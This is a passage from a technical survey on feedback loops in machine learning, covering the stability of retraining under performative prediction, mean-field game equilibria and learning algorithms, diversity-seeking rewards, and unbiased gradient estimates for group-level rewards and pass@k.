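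Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that $\rho = 1$ is also the sharp threshold for gradient descent on the latest data. Below 1, gradient descent always converges with a suitable step size. At 1 or above, it fails to converge in some cases, whatever step sizes are used. They also compare updating the deployed model after every data point with collecting many points between deployments. Both methods converge below the threshold. In their experiments, frequent deployment generally did better when the model had a weak influence on the data, and waiting to collect more data did better when the influence was strong.

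### Converging to the worst model

The convergence theorem is about the stable point where retraining stops, and a second theorem limits how far that point can be from an optimum. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ is how fast the loss can change as the data change. For the coin, this bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.083.

With stronger influence, the bound can be too loose to help. If the coin has no bias of its own ($\mu = 0$), $\varepsilon$ is raised to 0.8 and $\theta$ ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, then $\rho$ is 0.8 and retraining converges to $\theta = 0$. The performative risk is $0.25 - 0.6\,\theta^2$, which is highest at that point. At a starting value of $\theta = 0.5$, the model forecasts heads with certainty when $X = 1$, the true chance is 0.9, and the loss is 0.10. Retraining then moves $\theta$ to 0.4 and then 0.32,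 and the loss rises to 0.154 and then 0.189 on its way to 0.25. Each refit reduces the loss on the data at hand, but deploying the refitted model makes the next data less predictable.

Whether the stable point is a failure depends on what the forecasts are for. The model at the stable point gives 50% odds to an event that has 50% odds, whereas the model with the lowest loss makes one outcome likely and then overstates its probability. A later section covers training that favours this second kind of forecast.

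### Just past the threshold

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when retraining fails at $\rho \geq 1$, no efficient algorithm can find the stable point in general, unless a large family of problems long thought hard can also be solved efficiently.

PPAD is a family of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find. Its defining problem involves an enormous network of one-way arrows, with at most one arrow into each node and at most one out. Given a node where a path begins, some other node must be an end of a path, and the task is to find one. Following the arrows always works, but the path may be exponentially long. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Finding one in a general game is as hard as any problem in PPAD, and nobody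 knows an efficient method. Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding a stable model belongs in the same group.

The central construction turns the search for a fixed point of any function $T$, an input that $T$ leaves unchanged, into a prediction problem with squared loss. In this problem, a model $x$ produces the data point $(1-\lambda)x + \lambda T(x)$. Retraining leaves $x$ unchanged exactly when $x = T(x)$, so finding a stable model also finds a fixed point of $T$. If $\lambda$ is small, the data point is close to $x$, so the sensitivity is barely above 1 even when $T$ itself is erratic.

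A small $\lambda$ also requires a more accurate answer, so the hardness depends on the permitted error. In the sharpest version of the result, the problem is PPAD-hard at some $\rho$ no larger than $1 + e/0.0147$, where $e$ is the error allowed in the stability condition. For an error of 0.001, that bound is about 1.07. The shift in the data is linear in these instances, and the only complication is that each parameter has to stay between 0 and 1. Without those limits, the problem would reduce to solving a set of linear equations.

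The result concerns the worst case over problems with many parameters, so a particular bank's problem may be easy. Anagnostides and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for cases where $\rho$ exceeds 1 by no more than about the fourth power of the permitted error. They prove, without any assumption about PPAD, that beyond this range every method that learns about the data by refitting models needs exponentially many refits in the worst case.

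### Rotating between models

The alternating example has no stable forecast, so no search can find one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids both this problem and the difficulty of the search by letting the learner draw its model at random from a list. Such a mixture is stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced.

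Suppose the learner in the alternating example refits to all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest batch as in plain retraining. The best forecast is then the average of past outcomes. Starting at 1, the forecasts are 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, and they approach ½. About half of them are at ½ and produce the outcome 0, while the others are slightly lower and produce the outcome 1. The best fixed forecast for an even mix of zeros and ones is ½, so refitting keeps the forecast near ½. Deploying ½ every time would not be stable, because the outcome would then always be 0.

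The general theorem uses regret, a concept from online learning. An algorithm's regret after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero for any sequence of losses, including losses that an opponent picks after seeing the algorithm's choice. Gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps has this property for convex losses, and so does refitting to all past data when the loss is strongly convex.

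Farina and Perdomo prove that a uniform mixture over the models $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ from any such algorithm is stable up to an expected error of regret divided by $T$. To see why, pick any fixed alternative $\theta'$. The mixture's disadvantage against it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta_t) - \ell(z;\theta')\big].$$

The learner observes one data point per round, not these averages. But it commits to $\theta_t$ before the data point arrives, so the difference between the observed loss and the true average is zero-mean noise, which cancels in expectation over the rounds. This leaves the observed loss of the learner minus the observed loss of $\theta'$, which cannot exceed the regret. The argument uses no property of $D$, because the algorithm's guarantee holds against any opponent that chooses the data after the learner commits to a model,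 including a population that reacts to each model. For the same reason, the proof extends to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, as a listener's taste depends on years of recommendations, and to several companies whose models jointly shape the data.

This is a weaker kind of settling than the convergence theorem provides:

- The guarantee covers the average over all rounds. The latest model may keep moving for ever, and an individual model in the mixture may be a poor fit to its own data, as ½ is above.
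- A stable mixture can have a high performative risk. The worst-case coin forecast of $\theta = 0$ counts as a stable mixture with one member, and Farina and Perdomo list the question of when stability implies good performance as open.
- The loss has to be convex for these standard algorithms to qualify, and the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that when the loss isn't convex, even approximately stable mixtures may not exist. Its example uses the loss $1 - (z-\theta)^2$, where the outcome $z$ and the forecast $\theta$ are between 0 and 1, so the loss is lowest when the forecast is as far from the outcome as possible. If the outcome always copies the forecast, every mixture has a loss of 1. But on the data from any mixture, at least one of the constant forecasts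 0 and 1 would cut the average loss by at least a quarter, so no mixture is even approximately stable.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops* is mainly about how many deployments are needed. With a merely convex loss, the error of the no-regret mixture falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ deployments, so an error of 0.001 takes on the order of a million deployments. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a large social media platform, which may have plenty of data but deploy only a few dozen new models a year. Their algorithm needs about $d\log(1/e)$ deployments to reach an error of $e$ for a model with $d$ parameters, leaving out constants and smaller factors. For ten parameters and an error of 0.001, that is about 70.

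The method deploys a model near the middle of the region still under consideration, measures the average gradient of the loss on the resulting data, and uses the gradient to cut away part of the region. After enough cuts, it computes how much weight each deployed model should have, without any more deployments. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better when the permitted error is below $1/d$. The factor of $d$ limits the saving to small models. By this formula, a language model with a billion parameters would need billions of deployments. The older bound of $1/\sqrt{T}$, which has no explicit factor of $d$, would be better for such a model but still impractical.

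When $\rho$ is at most 1, the learner also doesn't need to randomize. Farina and Perdomo prove that averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture then gives a single stable model. This result includes $\rho = 1$, where plain retraining can fail, and the method avoids the slowdown that occurs in retraining as $\rho$ approaches 1.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the mixture approach to reinforcement learning, where the deployed policy changes the environment it acts in. It guarantees a local form of stability without assuming special structure in the environment. It also proves that no algorithm can achieve the global form without some remaining error when the learner gets only local feedback from trajectories.

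### A world that also drifts by itself

All of these results attribute changes in the data to the models. A bank's records also change with interest rates and recessions. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, therefore split the data in round $t$ into two parts:

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-w_t)\,D(\theta) + w_t P_t.$$

A share $w_t$ of the data comes from a distribution $P_t$ that changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Only the remaining share responds to the model, so the contraction factor drops from $\rho$ to $(1-w_t)\rho$. For example, the original theorem does not cover a problem with $\rho = 1.5$, but the factor drops to 0.75 if half the data come from people the model does not affect.

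The drawback is that the stable point now moves. Each retraining closes part of the gap to the current stable point, but then outside conditions change and widen it again. If retraining multiplies the gap by 0.75 and the stable point moves by 0.01 each round, the gap ends up at most 0.04. Lee and Zrnic measure the extra loss over all rounds compared with deploying the right stable point each time, and they bound it by a constant plus a multiple of the total distance the stable point travels. Retraining on recent data therefore copes with slow drift, but the bound guarantees little when outside conditions change quickly.

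### Strong influence and a stable signal

Real platforms may influence their data far more than these convergence conditions allow. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that retraining can still settle on something useful if outcomes contain a component that doesn't depend on the model. The paper's example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently. In the model, a video's average watch time is $\alpha f^* + \beta f$, where $f^*$ is the stable signal, perhaps the video's quality, and $f$ is the platform's current prediction. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback, not the smoothness of the loss.

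The platform refits by least squares with a penalty of $\delta$ times the squared prediction, which shrinks predictions towards zero. Setting the derivative to zero for each video gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by $\beta/(1+\delta)$, so retraining converges when $\delta$ is large enough to bring that factor below 1 in size. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, so that the platform's own prediction has twice the weight of the signal, and start from a prediction of zero. The predictions, as multiples of $f^*$, are:

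| Round | No penalty ($\delta = 0$) | Penalty $\delta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.704 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.802 |
| Limit | none | 1 |

The penalty also erases the effect of bad initial predictions. Suppose video A has a signal of 3 and video B a signal of 1, but the platform starts by predicting 0 for A and 9 for B. Without a penalty, B stays ahead forever because its early lead keeps doubling. With $\delta = 2$, the predictions after four rounds are 2.41 for A and 2.58 for B, and A overtakes B in the fifth round.

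In general, the limit is $\alpha f^*/(1+\delta-\beta)$, so its scale depends on the penalty $\delta$. It equals $f^*$ here only because of the numbers chosen, and a penalty of 4 would give a third of $f^*$. The predictions are also inaccurate. At the limit with $\delta = 2$, the platform predicts a watch time of $f^*$, but the actual average is $f^* + 2f^* = 3f^*$. Hardt therefore claims only that the *direction* of the signal survives, meaning the ranking of the videos and the relative sizes of their predictions.

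This limit also differs from the stable point of the original problem without a penalty, which is $\alpha f^*/(1-\beta)$, or $-f^*$ here. That stable point is perfectly accurate, since a prediction of $-f^*$ produces an average outcome of $f^* - 2f^* = -f^*$, but it ranks the videos in reverse order of quality. (Negative watch times make no sense, but a score measured relative to an average could behave this way.) Anagnostides and colleagues warn that forcing convergence with a stronger penalty may eliminate the meaningful stable points. In this case, the penalty replaces the accurate stable point with an inaccurate one that ranks the videos in the correct order.

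Hardt also shows how to calculate the strength of the feedback from two refits. Each change in the predictions is exactly $\beta/(1+\delta)$ times the previous one. In the table the prediction rises by 0.333 and then by 0.222, a ratio of ⅔, and multiplying by $1+\delta = 3$ gives $\beta = 2$. The signal and the original stable point can then be calculated from $\beta$. Where only the ranking matters, the platform can rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each refit instead of using a penalty. If $\beta$ is positive, this recovers the signal's direction from any start except the exact opposite of the signal. If the signal contributes 10% of the outcome and the platform's influence 90%, the tangent of half the angle to the signal is guaranteed to fall by at least 10% per round.

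Much of this assumes that outcomes respond linearly, and by the same amount for every video. Hardt extends the convergence result to feedback that varies between items, but the limits may then rank items differently from their signals. Suppose video A has a signal of 3 and no feedback, and video B has a signal of 2 and feedback of 2. With $\delta = 2$, A settles at $3/3 = 1$ and B at $2/1 = 2$, so the worse video ranks higher because the model influences its audience more.

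The theory still covers some nonlinear responses. If the probability of a click is a logistic function of $\alpha f^* + \beta f$, and the platform trains with the matching logistic loss, the same recursion holds for the function's argument. It doesn't extend to threshold responses, though. In the alternating example, where forecasts below ½ produce the outcome 1, a penalty of $\delta = 2$ stops the alternation by holding the forecast at ⅓. The outcome is then 1 every time, and the loss is 0.444, compared with 0.25 at the optimum.

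The recursion also requires every video to keep appearing in the data. In Hardt's analysis, the platform can show some videos far more than others, but if it stops showing a video, it gets no watch times to correct that video's low prediction. The same algebra applies to language models trained partly on their own text, where fresh human writing is the signal. A later section discusses that case.

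Calling $f^*$ quality is an interpretation. Mathematically, it is the part of the outcome that does not respond to the predictions. For videos, that could be the pull of a misleading title, and in loan records it could be the effect of a local recession as easily as an applicant's reliability. Retraining recovers $f^*$ just as accurately when it reflects something other than quality.

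## What changes when the reward depends on a population of policies?

When many learners act at once, each learner's reward depends on other policies that are also changing. A bank's customers, by contrast, react to its model but don't train models of their own. The simplest case with many learners is a very large number of identical agents, such as drivers who all use the same route planner.

### A crowd of identical agents

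A mean-field game represents a population of agents by its distribution $\mu$, the share of agents in each state. An agent in state $x$, such as a position, chooses an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(x,a,\mu)$. Its next state may also depend on $\mu$. We write $J(\pi;\mu)$ for the expected total reward of one agent that follows policy $\pi$ while the population follows $\mu$, and $\mu^\pi$ for the distribution that results when everyone follows $\pi$.

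A best response to $\mu$ is a policy that maximises $J(\pi;\mu)$ with $\mu$ held fixed. A mean-field equilibrium is a policy that is a best response to the population distribution it produces, so it is a stable point. One agent among infinitely many has no effect on $\mu$, so the amount of computation does not grow with the number of agents. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the resulting training loop, which solves an ordinary single-agent problem, has the whole population follow the solution, and repeats.

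In mean-field control, one designer chooses the policy for everyone to maximise $J(\pi;\mu^\pi)$. The distribution now changes with the policy, so the solution is an optimum. Laurière and colleagues explain in their survey that this is also an ordinary decision problem, but its state is the whole population distribution and its action is a rule for every agent.

*Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2022) includes a toy epidemic that shows how much the two solutions can differ. At each step, a healthy agent either goes out or keeps its distance. Going out leads to infection with probability 0.81 times the infected share of the population. Keeping its distance prevents infection but reduces the agent's reward by 0.5. An infected agent loses 1 unit of reward per step and recovers with probability 0.3.

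In the long run, about 37% of agents are infected at equilibrium. An agent who always goes out then catches the infection with probability 0.3 per step and recovers with the same probability, so it is ill half the time. Its average penalty is 0.5, the same as for always keeping distance. A designer could lower the average penalty to about 0.32 by first suppressing the infection and then letting 37% of healthy agents go out at each step, the largest share that keeps the infection from growing. This is not an equilibrium, because when almost nobody is infected, each agent does better by going out.

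Economists measure this kind of loss with the price of anarchy, the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward at the worst equilibrium. In the earlier example of a recommender with a crowded option, it is 0.5625/0.5, or 1.125.

### Why crowding costs give a single equilibrium

The usual condition for uniqueness is Lasry–Lions monotonicity, named after two mathematicians who founded the field. It applies when the population does not affect how agents move and the reward splits into a part that ignores the population and a part $g(x,\mu)$ that depends on it. Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench-MFG*, give the version for a finite set of states. For any two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$,

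$$\sum_x \big(g(x,\mu)-g(x,\nu)\big)\big(\mu(x)-\nu(x)\big) \le 0,$$

and the condition is strict if the sum is negative whenever $\mu$ and $\nu$ differ. In plain words, when people move, the places that gain people must on balance become less attractive relative to the places that lose them. A crowding cost $g = -\alpha\mu(x)$ satisfies the strict condition because the sum is $-\alpha\sum_x(\mu(x)-\nu(x))^2$. A bonus of the same size for joining a crowd makes the sum positive.

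The strict condition rules out a second equilibrium. Suppose that a game has one decision, where $x$ is the place an agent chooses, and that $\mu$ and $\nu$ are both equilibria. An agent in crowd $\mu$ cannot gain by switching to the choices in $\nu$, and an agent in crowd $\nu$ cannot gain by switching to those in $\mu$. Adding these two inequalities cancels the part of the reward that does not depend on the crowd and shows that the sum above is at least zero. Strict monotonicity makes that sum negative unless $\mu = \nu$, so the two equilibria must be the same.

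When the reward includes a bonus for joining a crowd, the same environment can have several equilibria. Magnino and colleagues describe a beach with two bars, where agents are rewarded for being near a bar and near other agents. If the bonus for company is large enough, it is an equilibrium for everyone to gather at either one of the bars, because an agent that moved away alone would lose the bonus.

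However, a game that violates monotonicity can still have only one equilibrium. In *Mean Field Games Flock! The Reinforcement Learning Way*, Perrin, Laurière and colleagues (2021) study agents that earn more by matching their neighbours' velocities. This reward runs counter to monotonicity, but they note that mathematicians have proved that some versions of the model have a unique equilibrium.

Monotonicity is also different from the symmetry condition that gives fixed-reward training a hidden objective. In rock-paper-scissors, the sum above is zero for every pair of distributions, so the game is monotone, though not strictly, but it has no hidden objective. When a monotone game does have a hidden objective, every local maximum of that objective is a global maximum.

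### Best responses, averages and running totals

Best-response iteration, the population version of retraining, computes the best policy against the current crowd, moves everyone to it, and repeats. It never settles in the earlier example of a beach with two spots, where the equilibrium has 73% of people at the ice cream stall. If fewer than 73% are at the stall, it is the better spot and everyone moves there. The other spot is then empty and looks far better, so everyone moves there instead.

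Retraining converged under weak influence because the loss was strongly curved, but an agent's expected reward is linear in its own policy. A tiny change in the population can therefore switch the best response from one action to another. Magnino and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and actions, best-response iteration is not a contraction in any nontrivial game. In their one contractive example, the penalty for switching places is so large that every agent stays put whatever the population does.

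Fictitious play computes each best response against the average of all past populations instead of the latest one. After $n$ rounds, a new response has a weight of about $1/n$ in that average, so the swings shrink.

Online mirror descent keeps a running total of each action's value and converts the totals to probabilities with a softmax. In a game with one decision, this is the same as the earlier update, which multiplies each probability by the exponential of a small multiple of its reward. The table tracks the share of people at the stall, starting from an even split. Mirror descent uses a step size of 0.5.

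| Round | Best-response iteration | Fictitious play (average) | Mirror descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Limit | none | 0.73 | 0.73 |

In fictitious play, only the average policy converges. The latest best response still sends everyone to one spot, so the trainer has to keep a policy that reproduces the average. Mirror descent avoids this problem, but it doesn't converge if the step size is too large. In this game, each round multiplies the gap from equilibrium, measured in log-odds, by one minus the step size. A step size of 2 therefore makes the share alternate between 0.50 and 0.88 forever.

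Applying a softmax to only the latest rewards is a simpler way to damp the swings. At a temperature of 2, that process settles with 58% of people at the stall, because a softmax gives a nearly even split when rewards differ only slightly. Mirror descent can reach the true equilibrium because its totals keep growing as long as one action is better than another.

*Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (2026) summarises the known guarantees, which depend on the type of game: fictitious play converges in games with a potential (the hidden objective described earlier), and mirror descent converges in monotone games. Some of these results assume continuous time, where the step-size problem cannot arise.

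When there are several equilibria, these methods can find at most one per run. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) recasts the search for equilibria as an optimization problem, and finding several of them is one of its applications. Another option is to accept a weaker condition than equilibrium. The survey by Laurière and colleagues describes a variant of fictitious play that produces a list of policies, from which a coordinator draws one at random for all agents to use. In the limit, no agent gains by committing in advance to a fixed alternative, which is the same guarantee that no-regret learning gave for mixtures of prediction models.

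### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

The size of each update is a poor sign of convergence, because the updates in fictitious play shrink whether or not the average is close to an equilibrium. Researchers instead use exploitability, which is how much one agent could gain by deviating while everyone else follows $\pi$:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi';\mu^\pi) - J(\pi;\mu^\pi).$$

On the beach, an even split has an exploitability of 0.5, because a person at the stall gets 0.69 while the average is 0.19. Exploitability falls to 0.07 with 75% at the stall and to zero at the equilibrium.

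Exploitability is an average over the population, so it can be low even if a few agents could gain a lot by changing their policy. *On the Convergence of Model Free Learning in Mean Field Games* (Elie, Pérolat and colleagues, 2019) shows that if exploitability is at most $\epsilon^2$, at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the population could gain no more than $\epsilon$. For example, an exploitability of 0.01 guarantees that at least 90% of agents could gain no more than 0.1.

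A policy with zero exploitability can still be a bad one. In the large-population prisoner's dilemma, universal defection has zero exploitability. Universal cooperation is better for everyone, but its exploitability is 1 because a lone defector would gain 1.

In the 2022 experiments that included the toy epidemic, Laurière and colleagues used exploitability to test neural-network versions of fictitious play and mirror descent. Fictitious play needs an average of past best responses and mirror descent needs a running total, and neither can be computed by averaging or adding network weights. For fictitious play, they stored samples of the actions each past best response chose and trained one network to imitate them. For mirror descent, they replaced the running total with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy. Because this reference policy changes every round, the exact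 form of the penalty does not bias the final policy, whereas a penalty towards a fixed reference does.

They compared the two methods with three baselines on five games. The baselines were best-response iteration, a softmax version of it, and a method that greedily improves the current policy. The games ranged from the two-state epidemic over 50 steps to a maze on a 20-by-20 grid over 100 steps. In each game they calculated the best response exactly, so errors in a learned opponent did not distort the exploitability scores.

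Mirror descent had the lowest exploitability in all five games. In the epidemic game, exploitability fell during training for both new methods but not for the baselines, even though the monotonicity condition does not apply there because the crowd affects infection. On a game with 100 positions and 10 steps, an exact version of mirror descent without neural networks reached an exploitability of $10^{-12}$. The comparison uses each method's best run after a search over settings, so it is weak evidence of how each performs without tuning.

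Magnino and colleagues point out that researchers have usually tested such methods on isolated examples of their own. Their benchmark suite adds a generator of random games, so researchers can check whether a method's success depends on the example.

### When the crowd is too large to describe

The size of a mean-field game does not depend on the number of agents, but it still grows with the number of states. A learner that needs to know how rewards vary with the population must work with a distribution over all state-action pairs.

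In *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026) train a network to find a shorter description of the population. They test it on a routing game with 25 origin-destination pairs and 16 routes for each pair, or 400 combinations. The delay on a route depends only on the traffic on 56 road segments. The learner isn't given this structure and has to infer a useful summary from logged trips and samples of the population.

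With the same number of parameters and training budget, the learned summary predicted rewards better than baselines that did not fully exploit this structure, and it produced policies closer to equilibrium. With enough data, it approached the performance of a model that received the true population distribution. Makkar and colleagues also prove a limit on such summaries in games with several steps. Two populations can look the same now and diverge later, so a summary of the current population may not be enough to tell how good an action is.

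An agent may not need to observe the rest of the population, because when everyone follows the same policy, the states one agent visits are samples from the population distribution. In *A Single Online Agent Can Efficiently Learn Mean Field Games*, Zhang, Chen and Di (2024) use each observation to update both the agent's estimate of the value of its actions and its estimate of the population distribution. Their convergence proof assumes that best-response iteration is a contraction. For other games, they expect the method to need a stabiliser such as fictitious play.

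### Policies that are meant to differ

A game can also include several types of agent, each with its own population. The fifth game in the 2022 experiments has three populations on a 5-by-5 grid. The first chases the third, the third chases the second, and the second chases the first. Members of the same population also avoid one another. At equilibrium, all three policies must be best responses at once.

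A trainer may also want a handful of policies to differ as an end in itself, for example to give a robot several ways of walking in case one leg breaks. The reward for one policy then depends on the behaviour of the others.

Novelty search, a method from evolutionary computation, rewards a behaviour for its average distance from its nearest neighbours in the current population and an archive of past behaviours. Suppose a robot's behaviour is its final position on a line, the archive holds positions 0, 1 and 2, and the score uses the two nearest neighbours. Stopping at 5 scores 3.5. Once the archive also contains 4 and 5, stopping at 5 scores only 0.5. Adding a behaviour to the archive lowers the reward for repeating it, so the search keeps moving until it has filled the space.

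Fitness sharing divides a policy's score by the number of similar policies, usually counting more distant ones less. If 12 policies occupy two separate peaks with scores of 3 and 1, they all earn the same when nine are on the higher peak and three are on the lower. This is a population version of the inverse-probability reward, which settled at the same 75/25 split.

Another approach trains the policies together and adds a bonus for their average distance from one another. This bonus can favor clusters over an even spread. Four policies on a line from 0 to 1 have a total pairwise distance of 3.33 when evenly spaced, but 4 when two are at each end. One remedy is to score the group by the determinant of a matrix of pairwise similarities, because the determinant is zero whenever two policies are identical.

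Skill discovery gives one network a label $z$, called a skill, and trains it to behave recognisably differently for each label. A second network, the discriminator, sees a state $s$ and estimates the probability $q(z\mid s)$ that skill $z$ produced it. The reward is

$$r_z(s) = \ln q(z\mid s) - \ln p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is how often the trainer selects that skill. A state earns a positive reward if it makes the skill easier to identify than guessing would.

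Take two equally common skills and two rooms. Skill 1 spends 60% of its time in the left room throughout, and the discriminator is always accurate about the current policies. Skill 1's rewards still change as skill 2 learns:

| Skill 2's share of time in the left room | Skill 1's reward in the left room | Skill 1's reward in the right room |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | −0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | −0.22 |
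| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.22 | 0.47 |

Skill 1 should go right if skill 2 mostly occupies the left room, but it has more reason to go left as skill 2 moves right, even though the rooms haven't changed.

When both skills spend 60% of their time on the left, every reward is zero, so training changes neither skill. The objective is at its lowest possible value here, but a small difference between the skills is enough to push them apart. The average reward is highest, at $\ln 2$ or about 0.69, when each skill stays in a different room.

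There are two such optima, one for each assignment of skills to rooms. Both put half the population in each room. A crowding cost can therefore determine how many agents go to each place without determining which ones.

With an accurate discriminator, a trainer can treat these rewards as constants and still get the full gradient. The discriminator's probabilities for each state sum to 1, so the extra term cancels, as it did for an entropy bonus. If the discriminator is out of date, the rewards reflect earlier versions of the skills. Any difference the discriminator can detect also raises the reward, so two skills may end up differing only in some useless detail.

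### When there are only a few copies

The infinite limit removes two effects that matter in a small group. One is an agent's influence on the population it faces. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, everyone receives 4 times the share of cooperators, and each cooperator loses 1. With infinitely many players, no single player can change that share. The survey by Laurière and colleagues defines the finite version of such games with each player counted in the shares, so with $N$ players, switching to cooperation raises the share by $1/N$ and changes the player's own payoff by $4/N - 1$. For three players this is a gain of 1/3, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the others do, whereas the mean-field analysis predicts defection.

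The other effect comes from chance. Suppose identical copies choose between two identical rooms, and each receives a penalty equal to the share of copies in its room. In the mean-field equilibrium, every copy chooses at random and receives a penalty of 0.5. Two copies that do this end up in the same room half the time, so their average penalty is 0.75. With ten copies it is 0.55, and with 100 it is 0.505. Two copies that could see each other or had different labels could take one room each and receive a penalty of 0.5 every time.

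The survey explains that in a game with finitely many players, good policies generally need to depend on the other players' current states. The usual mean-field policy depends only on the agent's own state, because an infinite population that starts from a known distribution is predictable. Under suitable conditions, the most a player can gain by deviating from this policy falls to zero as the number of players grows.

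Even a large population is unpredictable when a shock hits everyone at once, and a policy that ignores the population's behavior can then do badly. Copies of one model can also make the same mistake at the same time, a risk discussed in a later section.

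## How can the gradient be estimated from samples?

The gradients in the previous sections came from exact probabilities. A trainer usually has to estimate the gradient from a handful of sampled outputs or from records of a few deployed models. If an output's reward depends on the model's other outputs, the trainer can sample more of them and recompute the reward, but if the reward depends on how customers or drivers react, the trainer has to deploy models to observe those reactions.

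### Scoring groups of outputs

The probability of drawing a particular group of $n$ independent outputs is the product of their probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. For a set-level reward $f$, the calculus behind REINFORCE then gives

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[(f(y_1,\dots,y_n) - b)\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla\log\pi(y_i)\Big].$$

If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, all $n$ terms in the sum have the same average. The gradient is therefore $n$ times the fixed-reward gradient for the per-output reward described earlier, which is the average score of groups that contain the output. A trainer who treats that reward as a constant gets a gradient that points in the right direction but is $n$ times too small. In the variety example, where $p$ is the probability of answering 5, the rewards for 5 and 7 differ by $1-2p$, and the derivative of $2p(1-p)$ is twice that.

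Ten separate groups of four require 40 outputs. Orney and colleagues need fewer outputs because they draw $N$ outputs, with $N$ larger than $n$, and form overlapping groups of $n$ from them. Eight outputs, for example, contain 70 different groups of four. The trainer scores each group, subtracts the average score of all the groups, and credits each output with the average result for the groups that contain it.

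Suppose the model gives the answers 5, 5, 5 and 7, and the trainer scores each pair 1 if its answers differ and 0 if they match. Three of the six pairs contain the 7, so the average score is 1/2. The 7 appears only in pairs that score 1, so its advantage is 1 − 1/2, or 1/2. Each 5 appears in one pair that scores 1 and two that score 0, so its advantage is 1/3 − 1/2, or −1/6.

This estimate is unbiased up to a constant factor. Any $n$ of the $N$ outputs are $n$ independent samples, so each group alone gives an unbiased estimate, and averaging these estimates introduces no bias even when the groups overlap. Statisticians call such an average a U-statistic. The baseline includes groups that contain the output being credited, but this only changes the scale. If the trainer uses every group and adds up the outputs' contributions, the expected update is $N/n - 1$ times the true gradient. The factor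 is zero when $N = n$, because there is only one group and no other to compare it with.

Scoring 70 groups takes little compute when the score is a count. To measure variety, Orney and colleagues have a language model label all the outputs for a prompt by strategy once. They then calculate each group's score from those labels. If every group needed its own call to a judge, the trainer could score a random selection of groups, which adds noise but no bias.

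### Counting an output against itself

The U-statistic is unbiased because each term in its average uses distinct samples. Suppose two samples from a model agree with probability 0.5, and a trainer estimates this rate by comparing each answer in a group of four with all four answers, including itself. Each answer agrees with itself, so the estimate averages $(1 + 3\times0.5)/4 = 0.625$. Comparing each answer with only the other three gives 0.5 on average. The first method is a plug-in estimate, which puts the share of the group that gave each answer into the formula $\sum_i p_i^2$ as if these shares were the model's probabilities.

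When the reward is agreement, this error does little harm to training, because every answer gets the same extra 0.25 and a baseline removes it. The error matters more when the reward is nonlinear in the shares. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.01 should get a rarity reward of $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6. But whenever it appears in a group of four, its share is at least 0.25, so its estimated reward is at most 1.4. Leaving the answer out of its own count doesn't fix this, because its share is then usually zero, which makes the estimated reward infinite.

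A trainer cannot get an unbiased estimate of the logarithm of a probability from $N$ samples alone, because the expected value of anything calculated from them is a polynomial of degree at most $N$ in the model's probabilities, and a logarithm is not a polynomial. A language model can compute the exact probability of a complete response, which solves the problem for rewards on whole responses. The probability of a final answer is much harder to compute because many lines of reasoning can lead to it.

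### Pass@k

With $q$ as the probability of a correct answer, pass@k is $1-(1-q)^k$, a polynomial of degree $k$, so an unbiased estimate needs at least $k$ attempts. The gradient of pass@k is

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-q)^{k-1}\,\nabla q.$$

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, point out that $(1-q)^{k-1}$ is the probability that $k-1$ other attempts all fail, the case in which one more success makes a difference. For $k = 8$, the full factor $k(1-q)^{k-1}$ is 3.83 at $q = 0.1$ and 0.0625 at $q = 0.5$. Pass@8 training therefore gives a problem more weight than ordinary training does when $q$ is below about 0.26, and less when $q$ is above it.

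On a single prompt, the factor only rescales the ordinary gradient, by an amount that depends only on $q$. A model that finds one proof half the time and a model that finds five different proofs a tenth of the time each both have $q = 0.5$, so they get the same pass@k score. The factor changes how much each problem counts but doesn't directly favor varied correct answers, although training less on problems the model already solves may preserve more variety.

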